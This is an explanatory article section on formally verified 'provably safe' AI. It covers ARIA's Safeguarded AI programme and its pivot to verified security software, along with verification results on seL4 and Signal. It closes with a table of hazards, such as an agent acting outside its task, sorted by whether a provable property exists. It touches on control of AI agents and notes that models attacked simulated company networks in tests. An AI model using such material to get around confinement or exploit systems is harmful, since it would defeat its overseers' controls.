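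Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is right, and it is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

Some proponents now concentrate on computer systems designed from the start for verification, where there is less disagreement. Even in software, however, proving that a program is secure requires a description of the program and what attackers can send it, while proving that it is harmless to others requires a description of every other program it might contact, including their undiscovered flaws.

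### What the programme had produced by late 2026

The largest public effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, and ends in 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for releasing powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

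According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to work on applications, including one on coordinating electric cars and home batteries on the power grid. ARIA also funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand on machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected AI companies' ordinary models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway, because the companies were improving so fast. ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple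 became an adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents produce verified software, starting with computer security. In September it opened a new funding call for security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. A separate team would attack these components. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed 30 November as the date applicants would hear the outcome, and had not yet named the winners of an earlier call.

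By the autumn of 2026, the programme had produced theory, tools still in development and preliminary work on applications. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. ARIA had not reported an AI system running a critical industrial process under the kind of guarantee first proposed. ARIA attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress, so the change doesn't refute the original idea. But it moved the work towards software, where the critics had always thought formal proofs were most practical.

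Results elsewhere suggest that this is a reasonable area to work on. Ammann cites an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including seL4, an operating system core, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have historically become very laborious as systems grow, but AI may reduce the labour. In a four-week project, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several security properties of parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed and the system identified the flaws. They did not verify the whole app, and earlier work by the Signal Foundation had made the task faster.

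Proofs about neural networks themselves are at a much earlier stage. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool converted what the network had learned into a short Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Nobody has done anything comparable for a language model's knowledge of virology or its skill at writing exploits.

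### Which hazards have a specification

A formal specification seems feasible when the harm is an event inside a computer or a machine and people can describe it exactly. The table sorts some hazards by whether anyone could now write down the property to prove.

| Hazard | Property to prove | What the proof would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in a firewall | No input makes the program read or write outside its own memory | Correct hardware and a correct compiler |
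| An agent acting outside its task | It opens no file or connection that is not on an approved list | The software that enforces the list |
| A DNA synthesiser making a known pathogen | It never produces a sequence that matches a fixed list | A complete list and an untampered machine |
| A DNA sequence harmful in some unknown way | None available | A theory of how any sequence affects the body |
| A model helping someone write exploits | None available for all requests, though testers can check a single exploit | A definition that covers every target and every partial answer |
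| Harmful advice or manipulation | None available | A definition of harm and a model of the reader |

The first three rows concern particular machines or actions, and none limits what a language model knows. The hazards developers most want to make milder are mostly in the last three rows. For those, a developer can prove something about a related question, such as whether certain documents influenced the weights, but then has to argue informally that the answer matters to the hazard.

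In computer security, another option is to prove something about the target. If a firewall provably has no memory errors, no model can exploit one, however capable it is, even if the attacker has stolen the weights or found a better harness. This protects only verified software, and only under the assumptions of the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Verified code also wouldn't stop an attacker who logs in with a reused password, one of the weaknesses in the simulated company networks that Claude Opus 5 and the Mythos models attacked successfully.
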